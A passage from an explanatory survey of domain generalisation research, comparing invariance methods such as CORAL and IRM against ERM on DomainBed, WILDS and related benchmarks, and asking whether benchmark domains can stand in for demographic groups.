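In the 2020 version, MMD had the highest average of nine methods under the second and third rules. A year later it was second to last and joint last of fourteen under the same rules, mostly because of DomainNet. Of the three, only CORAL stayed ahead of ERM throughout, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The code may have changed between the versions, so these shifts may not be due to chance alone, but a reader comparing two papers faces the same uncertainty.

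The spread over three repeats in the published version is another way to judge these differences. CORAL leads ERM by 1.5 points on Terra Incognita, and the standard error of ERM's score alone is 1.8. On OfficeHome it leads by 2.2 points with standard errors of 0.3, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison. But testing thirteen methods against ERM on seven datasets makes 91 comparisons, and about four or five of those would pass a 5% significance test even if no method differed from ERM.

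### Knowledge from pretraining

Nearly all the networks in these comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so if the held-out domain also consists of photographs, the network has in a sense already been trained on it. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a ResNet-50 with ERM in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network on the training domains, while linear probing updates only the final layer and leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. With enough training data, fine-tuning should normally perform better.

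| Held-out domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, art paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| OfficeHome, average of four styles | 67.9 | 65.5 |

Linear probing matches fine-tuning on the photographs in PACS but falls further behind as the images become less like ImageNet. By a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, the photographs are closest to ImageNet and the sketches are furthest away. On OfficeHome, keeping the features fixed gains 2.4 points over ERM, slightly more than CORAL gains there in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy on four test domains that resemble ImageNet rose as they froze more of the network's layers.

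Yu and colleagues conclude that many of these scores come from the pretrained weights rather than from what the model learned across the training domains. If so, the scores would hide real differences between methods, and a method would score higher for preserving ImageNet's features even if it did nothing to improve invariance.

The effect disappears when the pretraining uses images without labels. After pretraining with MoCo-v2, for example, linear probing scored 43.4% on OfficeHome and fine-tuning scored 57.3%. Switching to a smaller or larger network with labelled pretraining didn't help. However, I would not read the comparison as a pure measure of leakage.

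Features learned without labels are not yet separated by class, so training only a final layer on them may give poor results even when the pretraining images closely resemble the test domain.

The other leak Yu and colleagues measured comes from choosing a model by its accuracy on the test domains. They trained on half of DomainNet's six domains and tested on the other half, and did the same with NICO++, a dataset of photographs with different backgrounds such as grass and water. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on a single test domain, instead of the best in-domain accuracy, raised accuracy on that domain by 0.07 to 1.26 points, depending on the split. The largest gain exceeds CORAL's average lead over ERM in DomainBed. When they chose one model for three test domains at once, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%.

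They therefore propose changing the protocol to start from weights learned without labels, or from random weights, and to test each trained model on several domains. They reran ten methods this way on the five datasets in the table, using several test domains only for DomainNet and NICO++, which have enough of them. To save computing time, they trained 12 models per setting instead of DomainBed's 60. The figures are average accuracies.

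| Method | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, larger network (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

IRM's deficit against ERM shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.2. CORAL's lead grows to 2.1 points with the ResNet-50 and reaches 5.3 points on OfficeHome. With the larger network the lead nearly vanishes, and CORAL is 0.2 points behind on OfficeHome. So CORAL's lead, the best case for an invariance method in DomainBed, holds up under the new protocol but not with the larger network. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over the course of training and isn't designed to produce invariance, comes first in every column.

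Yu and colleagues also compared the rankings with those from networks trained from scratch, which is the cleanest test but the least practical. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the old protocol, and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two new ones. This is modest support for the new protocols, because with ten methods a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where unstable features still help

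A perfectly run comparison can't reward invariance if the unstable features still work in the test domain. In the earlier example of hospitals A and B, a classifier that also used the ruler and lighting scores beat one that looked only at the lesion. Across those two hospitals, the scores average 1.5 for malignant lesions. The classifier's accuracy in a new hospital depends on how much the link between the scores and malignancy has changed there:

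| Average of both scores for malignant lesions in the new hospital | Lesion, ruler and lighting | Lesion only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 67% | 84% |
| −1 | 20% | 84% |

The unstable classifier still outperforms the invariant one even if the link loses two thirds of its strength. On a benchmark built on the first or second hospital, ERM would beat even a perfect invariance method. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new domain.

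Many benchmarks appear to favour empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which aims for high in-domain accuracy, over methods that add an invariance penalty. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared large numbers of models and found that out-of-domain accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy along a nearly straight line, once both are on a suitable scale. Changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 image dataset) moved it along the line but not off it. The relationship was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificially corrupted images. Where the line holds, the method that does best in-domain also does best in a new domain, so a penalty that lowers in-domain accuracy should lower accuracy in the new domain too.

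Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this to test the benchmarks themselves. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line is therefore "misspecified" as a test of robustness to such features. They found that most of the leading datasets, from suites such as DomainBed and WILDS, still show it. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation sharply.

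*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, uses lung images as its motivating example. Many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to look for the tube. The model would appear excellent if the test images had the same tubes. The article adds that averaging over datasets can hide results from the few that do test for reliance on such shortcuts, as DomainBed's averages do with Colored MNIST.

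A line suggests that a benchmark can't reward invariance, but the lack of a line doesn't prove that it can. Teney and colleagues list other patterns, including shifts so severe that every model does badly. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the line. The test also relies on accuracy, which is a poor measure when one label dominates, as in the survey data discussed below.

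Other analyses of the datasets suggest the same. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates diversity shift, where the new domain has features that the old ones lack, from correlation shift, where shared features relate differently to the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, PACS has a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of 0.00. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remarked in 2020 that, except in Colored MNIST, the domain probably does not affect an image's correct label. Dong and colleagues note that the creators of NICO++ found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

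The same evidence can also be read as more favourable to ERM. If out-of-domain accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy under most real shifts, unstable features may rarely do much harm, and the benchmarks reflect the world accurately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this correlation can result from pooling test examples. They searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets where models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse, and found some that contain more than half of the test examples. Any search for failures will find a few, for instance among mislabelled images, but noise is a less likely explanation here because the subsets are large and their examples share recognisable content. On this account, a tie with ERM on pooled accuracy can hide groups of examples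 on which unstable features do substantial harm.

A better split would not guarantee that the invariance methods win. On Camelyon17, where Teney and colleagues found the trade-off, both CORAL and IRM scored below ERM in WILDS. *OoD-Bench* classes Camelyon17 as having mainly diversity shift, so the penalties may not be able to detect the kind of trade-off found there. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that removing unstable features is feasible when they are simple and change strongly between domains, like the colours in Colored MNIST, and that the subtle, many-sided shifts in DomainBed can violate these conditions. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM also shrank with more data, from 3 points with 500 training images (72.0% against 69.0%) to 1 point with 2,000 (91.0% against 90.0%).

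### Noisy labels

Colored MNIST also differs from the other datasets in that a quarter of its labels are wrong by design. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) asked whether label noise explains the difference between ERM and the other methods. Their theory concerns a linear classifier with far more features than training examples. Such a classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, by using irrelevant features to memorise the exceptions. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising makes the weights larger, so the solution it reaches depends partly on how many exceptions each kind of solution has to memorise.

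Suppose there are n training examples. An unstable feature agrees with the true label in a share γ of them, and noise flips a share η of the labels. The stable features always give the true label.

- A classifier based on the stable features has to memorise only the flipped labels, nη of them.
- A classifier based on the unstable feature is wrong where the feature agrees with the true label and the label is flipped, and where the feature disagrees and the label is intact. That makes n[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] exceptions.

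The stable classifier has n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) fewer exceptions to memorise than the unstable one. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.9, this advantage is 100 exceptions when there is no noise. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the stable classifier has 250 exceptions and the unstable one has 300, so the advantage falls to 50. Qiao and Low prove that if the stable features also need larger weights, by more than a constant times this advantage, the unstable solution is smaller with high probability. Noise therefore makes ERM more likely to use unstable features, while more data makes this less likely.

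In Qiao and Low's synthetic experiments, IRM, V-REx and Group DRO resisted the noise, and ERM did not. Clean benchmarks would therefore not show this advantage. But when Qiao and Low added noise to real datasets and used pretrained networks, they found no clear evidence that this robustness improved performance. They suspect that ERM's reliance on unstable features is a smaller problem in practice than in theory, and that the conditions of their theorem are hard to meet. The theorem covers groups that are present in the training data in different proportions, so it does not guarantee anything about an unseen group.

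## Whether the trained models became invariant

Step 3 of the argument is that the models trained with an invariance penalty became invariant. Accuracy doesn't show whether they did, so researchers have to examine the models' features.

### Measuring invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance with a domain probe. They freeze the trained network, compute its features for examples from several domains, and train a small classifier to predict the domain from those features. If the probe does no better than chance, the features have marginal invariance, at least as far as that kind of classifier can detect.

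The most detailed study of this kind is *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues subtract chance from the probe's accuracy, so that 0 means the probe learns nothing. With three hospitals, a probe that is right 70% of the time scores about 37 points. They apply the measure in three ways:

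- Across the training domains, which are all that a penalty can act on.
- Across the training and unseen domains together. This needs inputs from the unseen domains, but only after training has ended.
- Across the training and unseen domains together, separately within each class. This corresponds to conditional invariance.

Only the within-class version detects the failure that Zhao and colleagues constructed, in which the features match but the labels are reversed.

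A probe that predicts group from a model's features can also beat chance because prevalence differs between groups. Suppose a feature equals the true label, and prevalence is 10% in one group and 30% in another of equal size. A probe that assigns every ill person to the second group and everyone else to the first is right 60% of the time, ten points above chance, although the feature predicts the label perfectly. Galstyan and colleagues avoid this problem by using only data without label shift, which makes their results harder to apply to groups of people.

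Their probe has the same linear form as the network's final layer, so it detects only domain information that the final layer could use, though the final layer may not use it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this in networks trained on PACS and OfficeHome by adding the domain label to the features and forcing the final layer to ignore it. A probe can then read the domain directly from the features, while every class prediction stays the same.

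### Four sources of error

Galstyan and colleagues also split the error on unseen domains into four parts. They keep the network's features fixed and compare four error rates, shown here with invented figures:

| Final classifier | Error measured on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Training domains | 2% |
| Refitted to the unseen domains | Unseen domains | 8% |
| Refitted to training and unseen domains together | Unseen domains | 11% |
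| The model's own | Unseen domains | 25% |

The first 2 points come from underfitting, which grows when a strong penalty keeps the network from learning the task. The next 6 come from inseparable classes, whose features overlap in the unseen domain, so even a classifier built for that domain makes mistakes. Another 3 come from misalignment, where the classes are separable in each domain but no single boundary works for all the domains. The last 14 arise when such a boundary exists but training did not produce it. Refitting requires labels from the unseen domain, so it helps researchers diagnose the errors but does not give developers a way to fix them.

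They prove that a model will make no errors on the unseen domains if it makes none on the training domains and has one kind of invariance, in which the features within each class match across training and unseen domains. Tumour images from the new hospital then have the same features as tumour images from the old ones, so the classifier labels them the same way.

### Colored MNIST: invariance that stopped at the training domains

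The study's version of Colored MNIST has five domains of about 1,200 images each. In each domain, every digit has its own randomly chosen colour, represented by a list of 50 numbers. A network can identify the training digits by colour, but those colours don't help in a new domain. Galstyan and colleagues trained networks on three domains with ERM and six other methods, including CORAL, DANN, IRM and group DRO, at weights from 0.1 to 15.

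Every method, including ERM, made the training domains indistinguishable. ERM can do this because a network that gathers all the training images of each digit into one tight cluster also removes the differences in colour. The unseen domain remained easy to tell apart from the training domains, and the error there was usually above 80%. Almost none of that error came from underfitting or inseparable classes. The features still distinguished the digits in the unseen domain, but the classifier's boundaries were in the wrong places.

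The exception was the HSIC penalty, which measures the statistical dependence between the features and the domain. With a weight near 1, the features matched on all domains, including the unseen one, and the test error fell to 9%, the same as the training error. With a weight of 0.1, the error never fell below 70%, and with much larger weights the features collapsed and the training error rose. So on this dataset, the only method that achieved invariance on the unseen domain also solved the task. The evidence on IRM is limited, because its training failed at many settings on both datasets.

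### Camelyon17: invariance without better predictions

On the tumour images of Camelyon17, a DenseNet-121 network trained on three hospitals gave nearly the opposite result. For every method, the hospitals were about as hard for the probe to tell apart with the new hospital included as without it. The invariance carried over, but the predictions did not improve. In the better models, the largest part of the error came from inseparable classes, and the error on the new hospital did not correlate with how distinguishable the hospitals were.

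In the first few passes through the data, the hospitals could still be distinguished from the features, and most of the error on the test hospital came from the classifier. After that, most methods, including ERM, made the features more invariant, and the separation of tumour from healthy tissue in the new hospitals became erratic. Three CORAL runs with different random seeds all became more invariant but generalised no better.

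Galstyan and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with BYOL, a method that uses no labels, kept its features fixed and trained only the final layer. The hospitals are easy to distinguish in these features.

| Method | Features | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Trained from scratch | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM | Fixed | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM without weight decay | Fixed | 9.7% | 7.0% |
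| Group DRO | Fixed | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM | Fixed | 14.7% | 8.1% |

(Weight decay is the ordinary pull of training towards small weights.)

The fall from 28.7% to 7.7% can't be attributed to the lack of invariance, because the second model also had a different architecture and had learned from ImageNet. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

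### Neither necessary nor sufficient

They conclude that domain-invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The fixed features support the claim that invariance isn't necessary, since a model can reach a 7% error on a new hospital even though its features reveal which hospital each image came from. The networks trained from scratch support the claim that invariance isn't sufficient. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires an exact match within each class and no training errors.

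Invariant prediction doesn't guarantee a low error either, as the rule Ŷ = X₁ showed. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* (2022) gives a similar example with yes/no labels.

Invariance can greatly improve generalisation even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for the disease. The Colored MNIST result suggests that invariance can matter this much when the unstable feature is strong and the penalty's effect extends to the new domain.

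Invariance can also remove more useful information as the number of training domains grows. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* proves that if the best features match exactly across domains within each class, adding training domains can never increase the information they carry about the label. For example, a model would have to discard a sign that is reliable in two hospitals but not in a third. Whether this worsens performance in a new domain depends on that domain, because the discarded information might have been misleading there.

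### How IRMv1 can prefer the wrong predictor

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can fail to learn an invariant predictor even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves this with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1. The shape bit X₁ equals Y except in a share α of images, and the colour bit X₂ equals Y except in a share β. Only β differs between domains, so shape is the stable feature.

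Let α be 0.1, and let β be 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training domains. Write a for the model's output when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b for its output when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. (The outputs for the opposite cases are −a and −b.) A model that ignores colour has a = b. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in a domain if

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1).$$

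This has to hold for both values of β, so the terms containing β must balance by themselves, which requires 0.8(a² − b²) = a − b. This holds when a = b, and the best such model outputs 0.8. It also holds when a + b = 1.25, and the remaining terms then give a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. That model depends heavily on colour and still has a penalty of exactly zero.

The model passes because the penalty adds up errors that cancel. Where β = 0.2, the average label is 0.946 when both bits indicate +1, slightly below the model's output of 0.956. When the bits disagree, the average is 0.385, well above the model's 0.294. Scaling up all the outputs would worsen the first error and reduce the second by offsetting amounts, so the slope is zero. The ideal IRM constraint applies to each case separately, and this model violates it.

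Both models pass, so IRMv1 picks the one that uses colour, because it has the lower training error. The errors below are half the mean squared error.

| Model | a | b | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | New domain, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
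| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raising the penalty weight moves the solution from the ERM row towards the IRMv1 row, which makes the model rely more on colour. Extra training domains don't help if β is below 0.28 in all of them.

The example has limits. All these models except the constant one choose between +1 and −1 by shape, so they are as accurate as each other in every domain and differ only in confidence. The problem disappears when α is between about 0.15 and 0.85. In the original Colored MNIST, where α is 0.25, IRMv1 favours shape. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images with the problematic settings, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on the new domain, not worse. The gap became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

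Random variation in the data is another problem. With α = 0.25 in all three training domains, the exact version of the IRMv1 constraint yields the shape predictor. If α is instead 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 in the three domains, and β shifts by similarly small amounts, the only model that satisfies the constraint outputs 0 for every image.

### Measurements on unseen domains since 2025

Kamath and colleagues also study when invariance across training domains extends to other domains. For inputs with finitely many values, they prove that almost any two training domains are enough for the ideal form of IRM if all domains lie on an analytic (very smooth) curve. If the curve is only continuous, even infinitely many training domains can be too few. Nobody knows whether a given set of real domains lies on an analytic curve, so researchers have to measure invariance on the unseen domain itself.

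Few recent studies check whether the trained models became invariant. Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026), in *HypCBC*, trained probes on three medical datasets and found that the probes were worst at identifying the domain from features compressed to two numbers. On Camelyon17, those features still separated tumour from healthy tissue with an AUROC of up to 99%. But every domain in the probe experiment also supplied training data, so the experiment measured invariance only on domains seen in training.

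*CFL* (2025) does examine unseen domains. Training pulled the cartoons and sketches of PACS together in feature space, and the photographs and paintings, which were not in the training data, also moved closer. Distances alone are hard to interpret, though, because halving every feature also halves the distances without removing any information about the domain.

The best measurements come from pathology, where many teams now start from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it tested strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten such models to ignore scanner and staining differences. They then examined images from five Dutch hospitals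 that had supplied no fine-tuning data.

For a model called Phikon-v2, they sorted the images into clusters by their features and scored how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the diagnoses, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match:

| Phikon-v2 | Match with hospital | Match with tumour or healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.67 |

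Here the invariance clearly extended to new hospitals, and the diagnosis became easier to read from the features. An older model, Phikon, improved much less. Its robustness index on these hospitals rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, where a higher index means the features reflect tissue type more than hospital. The ten models also improved slightly on general benchmarks, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of slide-level tasks. Filiot and colleagues note that their index doesn't directly measure how much a shift affects performance on a specific task, such as predicting survival.

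Two other studies partly address this gap. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 models on a related measure, and the scores correlated closely with how much classifiers built on those models relied on shortcuts. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several foundation models with a form of MMD. The classifiers improved consistently, including on hospitals that had supplied no data.

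### Missed, or reached without helping

In some of these cases, the method did not produce an invariant model. Most methods on Colored MNIST learned features that matched only across the training domains, and in the two-bit example the IRMv1 penalty allowed a model that uses colour. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise constructed a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. Low scores in these cases are evidence against the training methods, but they don't show how a truly invariant model would have done.

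In other cases, the model became invariant and it didn't help. The main real example is the networks trained from scratch on Camelyon17, though their measured invariance was approximate. An extreme example is features that collapse under a very large penalty. Kamath and colleagues also describe a case with two truly invariant predictors. In the most extreme new domain, the one that IRM picks always has an input of 0, so it does no better than a constant guess.

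Most of the scores in DomainBed and WILDS can't be placed in either group, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the features became invariant. Where IRM scored far below ERM, as on the RxRx1 cell images, the penalty may have destroyed useful information, or the training may have gone wrong.

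## Whether benchmark domains stand in for demographic groups

Step 4 of the argument treats benchmark domains as substitutes for groups of people. How reasonable this is depends on the benchmark. Testing a model on held-out sketches has little bearing on how it would perform on a new group of patients, but testing it on held-out countries might be relevant.

### What the benchmarks hold out

The table sorts 18 datasets by the kind of domain missing from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected seven of them in DomainBed, and ten are from WILDS. The other is Geo-YFCC, a set of photographs that Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) sorted by country in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*.

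| Kind of domain | Datasets, with the domains they hold out |
|---|---|
| Image style or artificial change | PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet (styles); Rotated MNIST (angles); Colored MNIST (mixes of colour and label) |
| Place, device or source | Terra Incognita, iWildCam (cameras); Camelyon17 (hospitals); RxRx1 (laboratory batches); VLCS (photograph collections); Py150 (code repositories) |
| Individual person | Amazon (reviewers) |
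| Country or region | PovertyMap, Geo-YFCC (countries); GlobalWheat (countries where the wheat grows) |
| Demographic group | None |
| Other | OGB-MolPCBA (families of molecules); FMoW (later years); CivilComments (new articles) |

FMoW is also scored by world region and CivilComments by demographic identity, but all of those regions and identities occur in training. The diabetes task in *TableShift* is one benchmark task that does hold out a racial group.

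Part of the reason is that suitable data are scarce. Koh and colleagues note that public fairness datasets are often small, have few features or involve toy problems, such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Data on health and crime are also hard to publish.

### Comments that mention an identity

CivilComments is the only dataset in the table whose domains have demographic names. It holds about 450,000 comments on news articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, or White. Koh and colleagues compute a model's accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity, and take the lowest of the 16 figures as the model's score.

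CivilComments labels each comment with the identities of the people it is about. The dataset can therefore be used to test whether a model treats a word like "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, but not whether the model understands comments written by Muslims. Because it doesn't record who wrote each comment, it can't be used to measure gaps between groups of authors, such as language software's worse performance on African-American English.

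| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Equal numbers from four groups | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| Four groups, with the CORAL penalty | 88.7 | 65.6 |
| Four groups, with the IRM penalty | 88.8 | 66.3 |

The four groups are toxic and harmless comments, each with and without a mention of Black people. CORAL and IRM appear to gain ten points over ERM, but drawing equal numbers of comments from the four groups gives the same gain without either method's penalty.

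These groups were also a poor choice for testing invariance. Each one contains only toxic or only harmless comments, so a CORAL penalty across them pulls the features of toxic and harmless comments together, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Unsurprisingly, the smallest available penalty weight was selected for both methods.

A low score in this dataset doesn't necessarily mean the group is a neglected minority. Models trained to balance the two labels correctly classified 72% of harmless comments that mention Black people, 73% of those that mention White people and 93% of those that mention Christians. In the test data, 32% of the comments about Black people are toxic, compared with 28% of those about White people and 9% of those about Christians. The other identities fall in between, in almost the same order on both measures. The models appear to have learned which subjects attract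 toxic comments, and so to mislabel harmless comments on those subjects as toxic more often.

### A reversed link between identity and toxicity

IRM clearly beat ERM in one experiment on these comments. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues built two training domains and one test domain for each of four identities, using the design of Colored MNIST with identity in place of colour. In every domain, half the comments were toxic and half were about the identity. Comments that were either toxic and about the identity, or harmless and not about it, made up 80% of one training domain and 90% of the other, but only 10% of the test domain.

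The models were logistic regressions on numerical summaries of each comment's meaning. Their accuracies were as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Identity | ERM, training domains | IRM, training domains | ERM, test domain | IRM, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

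IRM's errors were also more evenly spread. For the Black identity, a measure of the gap in error rates between comments about that identity and other comments fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points.

IRM's lead depends on the reversal. All three domains draw on the same pool of comments and differ only in the share s that match, so a trained model's accuracy is

$$s\cdot A_{\text{match}}+(1-s)\cdot A_{\text{mismatch}},$$

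where the two A's are its accuracies on matching and mismatching comments. For the Black identity, the published scores imply that ERM is right on about 93% of matching comments and 43% of mismatching ones, and IRM on 85% and 55%. That makes it possible to estimate the scores for test domains that nobody built:

| Share of matching comments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (average of the training domains) | 85.3 | 80.6 |
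| 70% | 77.9 | 76.1 |
| 50% (no link between identity and toxicity) | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| 10% (the actual test domain) | 48.2 | 58.1 |

ERM stays ahead until the share falls to about 61%. Even if the link disappeared, IRM would lead by only two points. Adragna and colleagues motivate the experiment with a realistic example, in which mentions of non-white people may be a strong sign of toxicity on a white supremacist forum and a much weaker one on a welcoming forum. In that example, though, the link only weakens. Moving to a forum where comments about Black people are much *less* toxic than the rest would be a more unusual change. In the full dataset, 28% of comments about Black people are toxic, against 11% overall.

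The experiment also favoured IRM because the researchers chose both methods' settings partly by accuracy on the test domain. The stable feature IRM found was probably comment length. IRM scored 62.3% in the test domain when the researchers summed the vectors for a comment's words, which gave longer comments larger numbers. It fell to 50% in every domain when they averaged the vectors, which removes the length. Length predicts toxicity fairly steadily on this platform but might not on Twitter, where the length limit is much tighter.

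Each identity appeared in half of the training comments, so the experiment is evidence about an unstable association with a group seen in training, not about generalisation to unseen groups.

### Regions and countries

ERM has a small lead on Geo-YFCC and on each of the remaining WILDS datasets that involve people or countries. Most of the differences in WILDS are no larger than the variation between runs or splits.

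| Dataset | Score | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, unseen countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Geo-YFCC | Accuracy, unseen countries | 22.4 | 21.8 | |
| Amazon | Accuracy, unseen reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

In FMoW, the model classifies the building or land use in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. ERM scores 32.3% in Africa, its worst region, and between 55% and 59% in the other four. The small number of training images from Africa can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania also has few and ERM does best there. On images from before 2013, at locations missing from training, ERM scores 69.1% in Africa, better than in Asia, Europe or the Americas, so the large drop appears only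 in later images from Africa.

Koh and colleagues suspect that label shift explains part of the gap between regions, since the African images show far fewer recreational facilities and far more single homes. The researchers used years as the training domains, so no penalty compared Africa with Europe, and the invariance methods could hardly have helped with regional differences.

PovertyMap holds out whole populations. It covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, and the task is to estimate a village's wealth from a satellite image. Models train on 13 or 14 countries and are tested on four or five others. The score is the lower of two correlations between estimated and surveyed wealth, one for urban places and one for rural places. Models do substantially worse in countries they weren't trained on. When the researchers spread the same number of training images over all the countries,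 including the test countries, the rural correlation there rose from 0.46 to 0.60.

PovertyMap probably comes closest to the differences that matter between groups of people. Its average wealth index ranges from −0.4 to +0.8 between countries, which is a form of label shift. The relationship between visible features and wealth can also change. Metal roofs indicate richer households than thatched ones in Kenya and Uganda, but Koh and colleagues point out that they may indicate poorer ones elsewhere. In training data drawn only from countries like Kenya and Uganda, the link between roof type and wealth would appear stable.

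Geo-YFCC is larger, with 1.1 million Flickr photographs in 1,261 categories from 62 countries, of which 40 are for training, 7 for validation and 15 for testing. Temples are the most common subject in Cambodia but rare in the United States. On new photographs from the training countries, ERM scored 28.5% and CORAL 25.5%. On the unseen countries, ERM scored 22.4% and CORAL 21.8%. CORAL therefore has the smaller shift gap (−3.7 points against −6.1) only because it scored lower on the training countries. MMD's results were nearly identical to CORAL's.

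Dubey and colleagues' adaptive method did better, at 23.4%. A separate network condenses a sample of unlabelled photographs from a country into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives this list along with each image. With a list from the wrong country, accuracy fell to 21.3%, so the classifier was using information about the country. Countries on the same continent had similar lists, which suggests how a new population might be placed near familiar ones. However, the method needs unlabelled photographs from the new country.

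A Flickr location records where someone took a photograph, but doesn't identify the photographer or the people in the picture. A tourist's holiday photos therefore count towards the country visited, so the country labels represent places more closely than populations.

### Individual people as domains

On Amazon reviews by people not in the training data, ERM predicts the star rating correctly 71.9% of the time on average, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%. The 10th percentile is 53.8%, whereas chance variation alone would put it at about 65% if all reviewers were equally predictable.

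Most of this inequality doesn't come from reviewers being unseen. On new reviews by people who were in the training data, average accuracy is 74.7% and the 10th percentile is 57.3%. Average accuracy is about three points lower for unseen reviewers, but the gap between the average and the 10th percentile is around 18 points for both groups. Koh and colleagues suggest that some people may write reviews that reveal little about their rating, and if so, an invariance penalty can't recover the missing information.

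Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, tested on a group with no members in the training data. The task is to detect stress from a wristband that measures sweat, pulse, skin temperature and movement. They trained on 32 healthy people, treating each person as a domain, and tested on 14 other healthy people and 25 people with opioid use disorder who were taking methadone daily. The patients supplied 14 recordings from before the day's dose and 15 from after it. Opioid use disorder is a medical condition, so these patients are not a demographic group in the usual sense, but the study has the design that step 5 requires.

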